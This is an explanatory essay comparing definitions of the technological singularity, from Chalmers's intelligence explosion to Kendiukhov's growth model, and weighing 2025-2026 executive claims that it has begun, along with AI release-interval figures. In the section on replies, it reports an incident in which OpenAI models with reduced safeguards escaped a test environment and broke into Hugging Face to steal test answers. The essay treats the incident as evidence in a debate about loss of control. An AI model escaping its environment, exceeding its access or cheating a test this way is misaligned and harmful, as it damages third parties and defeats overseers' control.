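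Eden asked whether the singularity is an event or a period, and whether it is unique. His definition leaves the first question open but partly answers the second, because no past transition involved superintelligence. But he also distinguishes a singularity of artificial minds, which he calls potentially one of the greatest threats to human existence, from a singularity of enhanced people, which could free them from disease and ageing. He imagines a race between the two, so there might still be more than one singularity in the future.

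### Chaisson's many singularities

Eden thought the physicist Eric Chaisson made a powerful counterargument by accepting acceleration and superintelligence but rejecting discontinuity. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) instead denies that the coming singularity is special. He uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, including the first galaxies, the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion and language. He expects a technological singularity soon, but sees no reason to think it more important than the others.

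Chaisson measures complexity by the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system every second. The figure is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 2 for a human body, 15 for a human brain and 8,000 for a modern fighter aircraft. For human societies, it roughly tripled between 300,000 and 10,000 years ago, then rose fivefold by the industrial age. It has since risen another fourfold in the most developed countries. The doubling time fell from about 170,000 years to 4,000 and then to 100.

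These figures are weak evidence about superintelligence. Chaisson warns that his measure does not necessarily track intelligence, and a laptop, at about 27 watts per kilogram, already scores higher than a human brain. He expects something more complex than people to appear, but declines to predict whether machines will dominate people, merge with them or live alongside them. In a reply printed with the chapter, Modis objected that nobody would accept that a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal.

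Energy flow also cannot measure how important a milestone is. If machines replaced people but used the same amount of energy per kilogram, Chaisson's chart would show no change. His claim is also compatible with von Neumann's remark, because an event could be one of dozens of great transitions in the history of the universe and still end human affairs as we know them.

### Combining Yudkowsky's three schools

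Eden's three features roughly match the three schools that Yudkowsky distinguished nine years earlier in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The accelerating-change school emphasises acceleration, the event-horizon school emphasises a break in what people can foresee, and the intelligence-explosion school emphasises the rise of superintelligence. Yudkowsky found it annoying when people mashed them together into "Singularity paste".

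Combining the three schools is risky because their strong claims conflict. As Yudkowsky pointed out, smooth curves are incompatible with the other two schools. Those two also conflict with each other, because the event-horizon school holds that nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter minds arrive, while the intelligence-explosion school predicts that those minds will rapidly become far smarter still. Eden's definition is therefore consistent only if each feature takes a modest form, such as a future that is very strange but not wholly unpredictable.

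Yudkowsky objects that placing the singularity at the middle of an S-curve is only a definition, with no argument behind it. The same objection applies to Eden's definition, because Eden lists three features without explaining why they should occur together. The intelligence-explosion school does have an explanation, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement in intelligence leads to further improvements, and the process grows only if each one leads, on average, to more than one other.

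A small difference in how many further improvements each improvement leads to could separate a modest gain from an explosion. If each leads to 0.9 others of similar size, one initial improvement results in ten in total, including the first, by the same formula as for the gaps between milestones, 1/(1 − 0.9). At 0.99 the total is 100. At 1.01 the total has no limit, and the thousandth round alone contains about 21,000 improvements.

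This condition concerns how many improvements there are, not how quickly they come. If each round took a year, growth by a factor of 1.01 per round would be exponential but would take about seventy years to double. An explosion in this sense could therefore be slower than the world economy's current growth.

### Chalmers's chain of machines

The philosopher David Chalmers made the chain of machines itself the definition. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, distinguished three senses of the word. In the loose sense, faster and faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the core sense, which he adopted, there is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. His argument that one will happen runs as follows:

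1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes no interruption, such as a war or a decision to stop.

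For the first step, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second step depends on how people build the AI. If they write a program or train a learning system, they can probably improve the method and produce a smarter AI. If they copy a brain, a more accurate copy will not be more intelligent than the original, though it might help researchers find a better method.

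The third step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He recognises that this is the weakest point, because gains that shrink from one generation to the next can add up to a finite total. Good's argument has the same weakness.

The argument also seems to need a single scale of intelligence, which may not exist. Chalmers avoids this problem by using two specific abilities instead. One, such as programming, must help create systems that are better at it. The other, such as scientific reasoning, must improve along with the first. Researchers could test programs for both abilities without agreeing on what intelligence is. This is an advantage over Eden's definition, which depends on a general intelligence that exceeds every measure of it.

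Chalmers also explains why successive generations of machines might get shorter and converge on a date. If each machine takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If speed stays constant, the intelligence milestones are the same, but reaching a hundred times the original intelligence takes 49 generations, or 98 years.

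Physics would stop the faster chain before it became infinite. Chalmers still thought the name "not altogether inappropriate", because speed and intelligence might reach the limits of what is physically possible. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he recalled his early fascination with the idea that all of human history might converge to a single point. He had considered this crucial to the singularity and was a little disappointed that later discussions had moved away from it. His own core sense of the term also moves away from it, since it does not require a limit date.

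The core sense does require the chain to run quickly, however. Hanson objected that rising IQ scores and cultural growth would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that scores rise by about three points a decade, which gives only 90 points in 300 years. His own standard is decades, which allows nearly as much time as Eden's.

### Infinity as the definition

A mathematical definition removes the need to decide how fast change must be to count as a singularity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, when it approaches infinity in a finite time. Kendiukhov prefers the strong form because people can disagree about which level of intelligence counts, but infinite intelligence would exceed any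 level they chose.

In his model, AI's intelligence grows exponentially while people design it, rising by a constant percentage each year because the designers' intelligence stays the same. Once AI is as intelligent as they are, it takes over the design work and its growth becomes hyperbolic, with the percentage growth rate rising in proportion to its own intelligence.

As an illustration, Kendiukhov assumes that AI doubles in power every 18 months and that people were a hundred times as intelligent as AI in 2019. The weak singularity then comes about ten years after 2019, and the strong one about 2.2 years after that. The gap between them depends only on the growth rate at the handover, which is about 46% a year compounded continuously (1/0.46 ≈ 2.2). If people were a thousand times as intelligent, both dates would be only about five years later. Kendiukhov treats his date for the strong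 singularity as a lower bound.

The model is much more sensitive to how AI's intelligence affects its growth. If the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of intelligence instead of with intelligence itself, the doubling times still shrink, but intelligence never becomes infinite in finite time. When Kendiukhov added random shocks, the explosion came anywhere between 25 and 200 steps into the simulation, and in some runs it did not come. Large shocks could also make hyperbolic growth look exponential, so observers might not be able to tell which was happening.

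The strong definition is clear, but nothing real can meet it. Kendiukhov accepts that intelligence can't become infinite and says the infinity represents a major change of regime. But such a change would have to happen at some finite level of intelligence, and he concedes that a growth model alone can't identify that level. The ambiguity he wanted to avoid therefore returns when anyone applies the definition to real machines.

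### Whether the name is a mistake

The computer scientist Toby Walsh thinks a singularity is improbable, and he also objects to the name. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) takes the singularity to be the point at which people build a machine that can redesign itself and whose intelligence then grows exponentially. He points out that exponential growth has no mathematical singularity. Walsh also expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, so he predicted a singularity in Kendiukhov's weak sense but doubted there would be one in his own sense.

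Walsh also objects that whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale. If intelligence doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year and plots as a straight line. The chess example in Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) shows how easily the choice of scale can mislead. Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, noted that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. He took this as evidence that exponential inputs can produce only linear progress.

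But an Elo rating is a logarithmic measure. A lead of 100 points gives a player a 64% chance of winning, a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points gives odds of a hundred to one. If a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating its original version grow exponentially. So whether chess programs improved linearly or exponentially depends on which measure is used, the ratings or the odds.

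Whether a quantity becomes infinite can depend on the scale used to measure it. The quantity 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1, and so does its logarithm, but ability measured as the percentage of problems solved can never exceed 100. A strict definition therefore needs to specify a scale and justify it.

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten argued that the name would be literally true only if the rate of improvement became infinite. He saw no theoretical basis for expecting that, and said virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. Christiano is right about the historical record, as von Foerster's data show. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but suggested that most people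 would call it a singularity if they rose far above today's, to 10% or 100% a year, for example.

In his next post for Princeton CITP, Felten considered a machine whose intelligence increases each year by an amount proportional to the logarithm of its current level. Its intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. Kendiukhov instead uses a logarithm for the percentage increase, which makes growth faster than exponential. Both models assume diminishing returns to intelligence, but growth accelerates far more in Kendiukhov's. Intelligence doesn't become infinite in a finite time in either model.

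Another commenter replied to Felten that nobody meant the word literally, just as nobody thought the technological singularity would involve an actual black hole. Vinge's comparison with the centre of a black hole supports this reply. In *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, Danaylov (2012) quotes or summarises sixteen writers and leaves the last definition to the reader. None of the sixteen definitions requires an infinite quantity.

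The reply is a good defence of Vinge and of Chalmers's core sense, but it does not help those who calculate a date from a curve that goes to infinity, because without the infinity there would be no date. The black hole metaphor also can't settle doubtful cases, such as whether a thirty-year transition is a singularity.

### Abandoning the word or keeping it

Some of the people most concerned with superintelligence have given up the term "singularity." Yudkowsky complained on his website that it had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and told readers to forget it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that people had used the term confusedly and in many different senses, and he focused on the intelligence explosion instead. The introductory website AISafety.info reports that researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people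 intend, no longer use the word much.

The replacements are more specific. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides Good's idea further by what AI has to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or both plus chip production. The software loop would run fastest, because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory.

Other writers use the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff", as Vinge did in 2005. "FOOM" roughly means a hard takeoff. The researcher Nate Soares's term "sharp left turn" describes a case in which an AI system's abilities quickly extend to many new fields but its alignment does not.

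With separate terms, people can describe views that the old word obscured. Christiano, for example, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers could cause a huge leap before AI starts improving itself, which would be a hard takeoff without an intelligence explosion. The new terms can also mislead, since Christiano's "slow" takeoff eventually leads to hyperbolic growth.

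None of these terms means the end of human affairs as we know them, or a limit to what people can foresee. That omission matters little to anyone interested in how machines might become superintelligent. But von Neumann and Vinge were talking about what would happen to people, and we would still need a term for their claims.

Others have kept the word but narrowed its meaning. The futurist Michael Anissimov, whom Danaylov quotes, wanted it to mean only greater-than-human intelligence that speeds up progress, not life extension or flying cars. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses it for the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that supporters of this hypothesis have not justified their assumptions about growth. His definition gives critics and supporters a common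 claim to argue about, although "quickly" is vague.

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, tries to turn the singularity from speculation into "a grounded prospect". Erden argues that the AI methods of the time had two basic faults: neural networks destroy old knowledge when they learn something new, and their internal structure is incomprehensible. He looks to evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how organisms' development shapes their evolution, for ideas about designing systems that could keep adding to their knowledge. Erden describes the singularity broadly, as AI-driven technological acceleration that may transform human life, so his proposal addresses how one might come about but doesn't settle what would count as one.

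### The definitions applied to three invented histories

Suppose that machines match the most capable person in year 0 and eventually become a thousand times as intelligent, on a scale that everyone accepts. They could get there in three ways:

- **Sudden jump.** Machines do not improve for decades. In year 0, human engineers switch on one that is a thousand times as intelligent as any person, and it never designs a successor.
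- **Thirty-year climb.** Machine intelligence doubles every twenty years until year 0. Machines then take over the design of their successors, and intelligence doubles every three years until it reaches a physical limit in year 30.
- **Steady growth.** Human engineers do all the design work, and machine intelligence doubles every twenty years throughout. It reaches a thousand times the human level in year 200.

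The sudden jump has the clearest break of the three but does not meet Eden's definition, because nothing accelerates before or after it. The table uses the strong claims of Yudkowsky's schools.

| Definition | Sudden jump | Thirty-year climb | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eden | No, there is no acceleration | Yes, if a break can last thirty years | No, there is no break |
| Chaisson | Yes, one of many | Yes, one of many | Yes, one of many |
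| Accelerating change | No | No, the old curve breaks | Yes, but no date stands out |
| Event horizon | Yes, year 0 | Yes, year 0 | Yes, year 0 |
| Intelligence explosion | No | Yes | No |
| Chalmers, core sense | No, there is no chain of machines | Yes, within decades | No |
| Walsh | No | Yes, from year 0 | No |
| Kendiukhov, weak | Yes, year 0 | Yes, year 0 | Yes, year 0 |
| Kendiukhov, strong | No | No | No |

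## The claims of 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has begun

In 2025 and 2026, several heads of technology companies said that the singularity was near, had begun or had arrived. They seldom defined the word, so readers have to infer what they meant from the reasons and images they gave. The fullest account is an essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who thinks a singularity can be gentle.

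### How a singularity could be gentle

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, opens with the claims that humanity is past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". Altman thought people were close to building superintelligence, yet life seemed less weird to him than it should have. Robots did not walk the streets, and most people did not talk to AI all day.

Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman's horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and placed him among those who expect a slow takeoff. This reading fits the essay, in which Altman wrote that researchers could already use AI to speed up AI research, which would give them better AI to work with. He accepted that this differed from a system rewriting its own code without help, and called it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described an economic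 loop, in which the value AI creates pays for more data centres, and another in which robots would one day build more robots.

In Altman's account, the change is gentle because people get used to each step. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. If AI improved by 30% every year and people always compared it with the previous year's, they would see the same modest improvement each time, even though AI would be nearly fourteen times as good after ten years. Altman wrote that technological progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is "one smooth curve".

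According to Kelly's argument about the moving knee, an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so its shape can't show that a takeoff has started. Only the loop of self-improvement could show that, and a strong loop would make growth faster than exponential. On the hyperbolic curve tabulated earlier, the quantity grows by 11% over the next year when ten years remain before the singularity and doubles when two remain, so the yearly steps don't stay manageable.

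Altman imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. If a technology normally improves by 3% a year, a decade of research each year would improve it by 34% a year, and a decade of research each month would make it about 35 times better in a year. Altman's reason for thinking that the takeoff has begun is the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but the steps stay gentle only while that loop stays weak, or if people somehow learn to adapt much faster.

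In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people had ignored AI more than they had got used to it. Someone who ignores a change may find it manageable only until it affects their job.

Altman also left unclear how much of life as we know it he expected to end. He wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, but that the decade would be unlike any before it in other very important ways. By von Neumann's standard, that human affairs as we know them can't continue, the 2030s would be a singularity for work and science but perhaps not for family life.

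### From the foothills to "in the singularity"

The declarations of 2026 were much shorter. On 20 May, after Google's annual developer conference, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Hassabis described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, not the event itself.

On 22 July, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). These advances included a security incident at OpenAI, in which two of its models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

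Three days later, Altman said in an interview on the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment." *Sam Altman* (Morse, 2026) lists the episode as "How to Start a Startup". Some reports describe Musk as endorsing Altman, but Musk's post predates the episode.

*马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says Musk wrote on 31 July that we are in the singularity, giving as his reason that AI had already surpassed people in many respects. That reason is too weak, because computers surpassed people at arithmetic in the 1940s and at chess in the 1990s. In the same report, Altman estimates that AI could already automate 30 to 40% of the work people do, and calls the change the largest economic one since the Industrial Revolution. His comparison suggests a transition like Hanson's, which would take decades and would not be unique.

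Musk made his boldest statement on 22 November, two days after the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes Musk as saying "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He was replying to a joke about the hypothesis and the value of AI companies. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that he did not name a model or offer specific evidence.

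On the same day, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving soon. He also criticised the industry for treating it as inevitable and said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

| Statement | What it names | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
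| Altman, June 2025: past the event horizon | A point already passed, then a long span | AI brings no lasting speed-up in AI research, or people can still turn back |
| Hassabis, May 2026: in the foothills | An approach | Progress levels off and no singularity follows |
| Musk, July 2026: in the singularity | The inside of a span | Unclear, since AI's lead "in many respects" has no threshold |
| Altman, July 2026: in the singularity | The inside of a span, though also "the moment" | Unclear, unless he meant the loop in his essay |
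| Musk, November 2026: superintelligence has arrived | A point | People still outdo AI at an important intellectual task |
| Wang, November 2026: superintelligence is arriving soon | An approach | It fails to arrive within a few years |

Hassabis's statement is the most cautious, but it is also hard to refute. He did not say how far away the singularity is, so his statement could still be defended if nothing happened for twenty years.

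Musk's November claim is the easiest to test. By Good's definition, a single important intellectual task at which people still do better would refute it. His earlier statements make it harder to know when he thinks the singularity began. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, notes that Musk had said much the same in January, in the year before, and as far back as 2017. Unless Musk means a span of at least nine years, some of these statements were premature.

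### Replies about research, control and goals

Shivam summarises comments that several critics made to Business Insider in response to Altman. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that AI had not met the threshold and that he doubted Altman believed it had. The month before, Russell noted, Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

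Russell's test addresses the central requirement of Good's intelligence explosion, which is that machines do the research. In a simple model, AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. If AI does half, research goes twice as fast. Doing a decade's research in a year requires AI to do 90% of it, and doing it in a month requires more than 99%. A "significant fraction" might therefore still fall far short of what an explosion requires.

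Anthropic's results in 2026 fit this picture. Its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. In one safety experiment, two human researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, and Claude agents later closed 97% of the same gap. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic concluded that its models still had poor judgement in choosing goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

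The schedule is weaker evidence about what Altman believes. In his essay, the takeoff starts at the larval stage, while people still do much of the research, so automating a large share of it by 2028 would be a later part of the same process. He and Russell could agree on how much research AI does and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". This is true if "singularity" means Good's runaway, but not in general, because Kurzweil's 2005 definition is a period of very rapid change with deep and irreversible effects. Yampolskiy's remark is still a good reply to anyone who infers the singularity from the speed of progress without looking at its effects.

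In Shivam's account, only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, agreed with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face incident as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could exploit software. The models found an unknown flaw, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions in the attack over several days.

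Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the same incident a drill. He wrote that a person at OpenAI had started it and that a physical firewall or the ordinary safeguards would have prevented it. OpenAI was also able to shut the models down. On balance, Marcus is right that this was not the kind of loss of control that matters for a singularity. If any temporary loss of control were enough, the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 much faster than its author intended, would also qualify. But the incident shows that a company can lose control of its models for days, which is a reason to doubt that it would always regain control.

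Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group proposed a stricter test to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He said the singularity would require AI that escapes human control and also sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models at OpenAI were still working toward a high score on a task people had given them. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, similarly told Business Insider that AI systems "do not want anything".

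None of the older definitions requires a machine to have its own goals, though such goals would make it more dangerous. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and such a machine could set off an intelligence explosion by doing exactly what people asked. Jackson's test reasonably tests for independence, but it would rule out Good's example if used as a test for a singularity.

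Marcus also complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. He therefore tried several definitions himself:

- **Growth beyond human control.** People can still shut AI down, he argued, and fail to do so mainly out of greed.
- **Kurzweil's merger.** People have not joined their brains to AI and become much smarter.
- **A future nobody can foresee.** He thought we were not there yet.
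- **Good's ultraintelligent machine.** Of ten tasks that he had chosen for a bet about AI, he counted no more than two that current systems could do.

His complaint is fair, since a claim with no definition can't be wrong. But he concluded that we are not there "no matter how you slice it" without considering the reading that suits Altman best, in which the singularity is a long period and we are in the early part of it. Kurzweil already thought in 2005 that we were in the early stages of the transition. The count of ten tasks also dates from the summer, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

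### A crossing that nobody notices

In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the situation to falling into a black hole. Someone who falls in crosses the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet from the inside "everything still seems the same as before". Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because AI systems could not keep learning as they worked, and he did not claim that people had crossed the horizon. He said that using one of these systems was like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

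If nobody can feel the crossing, daily life would seem just as normal right after it as right before. That normality is therefore not evidence for Altman's claim that the crossing was gentle or for his critics' claim that there was no crossing.

People can date the crossing of a horizon even if they can't feel it. An astronaut with a theory of gravity and a measurement of a black hole's mass can calculate where the horizon is and when he will cross it. He could still be wrong, because physicists define the horizon by whether light can ever escape, and that depends on the future. If enough matter falls in after him, he may already have been inside when he thought he was still outside.

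Nobody has a comparable theory of how much AI a society can adopt before it can't turn back. Evidence that a society has passed that point would have to come from other sources, and which sources are relevant depends on what passing it is supposed to mean.

If the singularity is a point of no return, the best way to tell whether we have passed it is to try to turn back. Suppose that governments try to stop the training of new models in 2028 and succeed, then try again in 2032 and fail. We would have passed the point between those dates. If they never try, the date could remain unknown. The shutdown of two models after the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence that we have not passed it, because it shows only that one company could stop one experiment.

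Such a point may also come earlier for some people than for others. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case they need them. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who was among them, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A company that stopped alone would fall behind, but all of them together could still stop the process. Marcus's point about greed is relevant because being unwilling to stop can have the same result as being unable to. An astronaut outside the horizon who never fires his engine falls in just as surely as one whose engine has failed.

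Measuring dependence is a way to measure irreversibility without waiting for a crisis. The transition to farming became irreversible when there were more people than foraging could feed. To measure dependence on AI, a hospital or a bank could switch off its AI systems for a day each year and record which services failed. If the failures grew from year to year, researchers could estimate when going back became impractical.

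If the crossing is the start of self-improvement, researchers could compare teams that use AI with similar teams that don't, and see whether the AI teams' advantage grows with each new model. The result would come late, as it does for recessions. American economists didn't announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007.

Tests could date a crossing into superhuman ability. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that measures how well AI can teach itself new skills. On 24 July the best model scored 30.2%, while people generally scored close to 100%, though newer models have since done better. Passing every such test would show that a model could match people at those tasks, but not that people could no longer turn back.

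Bostrom's image also leaves open how long life would seem normal after the horizon is crossed. The fall from the horizon to the centre takes at most about 15 microseconds in a black hole with the mass of the Sun, but it can take about four hours in one with the mass of a billion Suns. A week without dramatic change is therefore no evidence against a crossing in 2025. Several decades without it would be, unless those who claim the crossing happened can explain why the normal period should last so long.

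### After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof in November changed the evidence more than the definitions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that we supposedly have superintelligence but still don't have cars that can drive themselves everywhere, even though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* reports some of the replies to LeCun. One person pointed out that the teenager had had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars were already carrying paying customers.

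LeCun's examples are a good objection to the word "unequivocal", but they don't settle whether superintelligence exists, because Good's definition covers intellectual activities, which may not include driving. The division of labour in mathematics is more relevant. As Carl Franzen wrote in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. If people do these things better than AI, then AI does not yet surpass them at every intellectual activity, but it may if people do them only out of habit.

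Franzen concluded that we are not yet in a "post-human Singularity" but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Crossing the threshold of the singularity would mean being in it, so he must have meant the threshold of something else. His own alternative, the industrialisation of theoretical research, would fit better.

Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, suggested that the singularity's beginning might look like six days in late November. His list includes the Riemann proof, rival proofs of another old conjecture, a proposal for a theory of quantum gravity and the identification of an artist from 1808. It also includes Wang's essay, but that essay warns that superintelligence is coming, which doesn't show that it has arrived.

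By then, people had proposed several dates for the start of the singularity. Altman had said humanity was past the horizon by June 2025, and Bauschard's six days came about 17 months later. That difference hardly matters if the whole transition takes decades, but if it takes months, as in a hard takeoff, at least one of the two must be badly wrong.

Others used the word "singularity" without claiming that one had begun. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), part of a package of articles called "Welcome to the Singularity", collects remarks by six people on human values, brain implants and machine consciousness. None of the six defines the term in the article.

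### Disagreements about facts and about the word

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the speakers would still disagree if they knew exactly what AI could do and what effects it was having. Yampolskiy and Altman probably would, because Yampolskiy requires more than rapid progress for a singularity and Altman seems not to. Musk and LeCun might also still disagree, since Musk can accept that cars don't drive themselves everywhere and still call a machine that proves famous theorems superintelligent.

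If Altman seriously meant his event horizon as a point of no return, he and Wang disagree about a fact, because Wang thinks that what people do in the coming year could still change the outcome. If Altman meant only that AI had begun to help improve itself, as Kahn thought, they do not disagree on this. Two experts in South Africa had a purely factual disagreement. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that they agreed on the test but not on whether it had been met.

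Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, accepted that a gentler singularity might be under way but saw no evidence of a runaway beyond human control. These views are compatible because the word "singularity" covers both scenarios, and the first can happen without the second.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, argue that AI meets neither of their two conditions for a singularity, which are recursive self-improvement and an intelligence that exceeds the human kind. But they also doubt that the second condition, one of the usual tests, makes sense. They think there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are climbing, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. That would make the second condition impossible to apply, rather than unmet. Chalmers's approach avoids this difficulty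 because it relies on particular abilities, such as programming.

In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Smith (2026) asked whether people concerned with AI safety were having the right argument. Nearly every discussion he heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He had grown more sceptical that so much should depend on that one event.

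Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will end in superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If so, AI's success at producing proofs that a computer can check is weaker evidence than it seems of how it would run a hospital.

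Kapoor and his co-authors, like Altman, expect large changes without a sudden break, but for different reasons. Altman thinks change will be very fast and people will adapt to it, while Kapoor and his co-authors expect the speed of adaptation to determine the speed of change. The two views predict different things about the next ten years. If institutions set the pace, a machine could surpass every mathematician in 2027 while courts, schools and hospitals took decades to reorganise around it. Vinge's superhuman mind might then exist long before human affairs changed as von Neumann described.

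## AI releases and task lengths as a sequence with shrinking intervals

Recent AI is a better test of the milestone idea than farming or printing, because AI models have exact release dates and outside groups measure what they can do. People who think a singularity has begun often cite how quickly new models and results now follow one another. If the gaps between milestones keep shrinking by a constant ratio, the milestones converge on a date that anyone can calculate and compare with what happens.

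### The gaps between Anthropic's models

Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, according to Forbes figures that Shivam reports. The next two gaps between Anthropic's frontier models were 186 and 73 days, and the average gap in 2026 was about 60 days.

The first two ratios are 186/444 = 0.42 and 73/186 = 0.39. If the ratio had stayed at 0.4, the next gaps would have been 29 days, 12 days, 5 days and so on, adding up to about 49 days. The 73-day gap ended on 5 February 2026, so all later Anthropic models, infinitely many of them, would have come out by 26 March. Claude Opus 4.7 came out in mid-April, about three weeks after that.

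The steady ratio also depends on leaving out Claude Opus 4.1. Jankowski's *Cadence ate the eval window* dates that model to 5 August 2025, in the middle of the 186-day gap. The table restores it and adds later releases, using dates from *AI Model Release Timeline*, monkfrom.earth's *Four Frontier AI Models Shipped in Eight Days* and TensorFeed.

| Model | Release date | Days since the model above |
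|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 444 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 16 April 2026 | about 70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | about 54 |

The gaps on this list fall once, from 444 days to 75, and then stay between 54 and 111 days. They don't shrink by a steady ratio, so there is no date on which the sequence would converge.

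Even this list is selective. It leaves out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out during the 444-day gap, and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out shortly before Fable 5. It also leaves out Mythos Preview, which only invited customers could use and which would add a gap of about a week. Version numbers are partly a marketing decision, as the Forbes analysis notes, so a company can shorten its gaps by splitting the same progress into more releases.

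Release counts across the whole industry vary even more. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* counts 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts only the flagship models of seven companies and gets 8, 12 and 24 for the same years. Of the 223 releases Keenable counted from 2018 to July 2026, only 27 took the lead on benchmarks.

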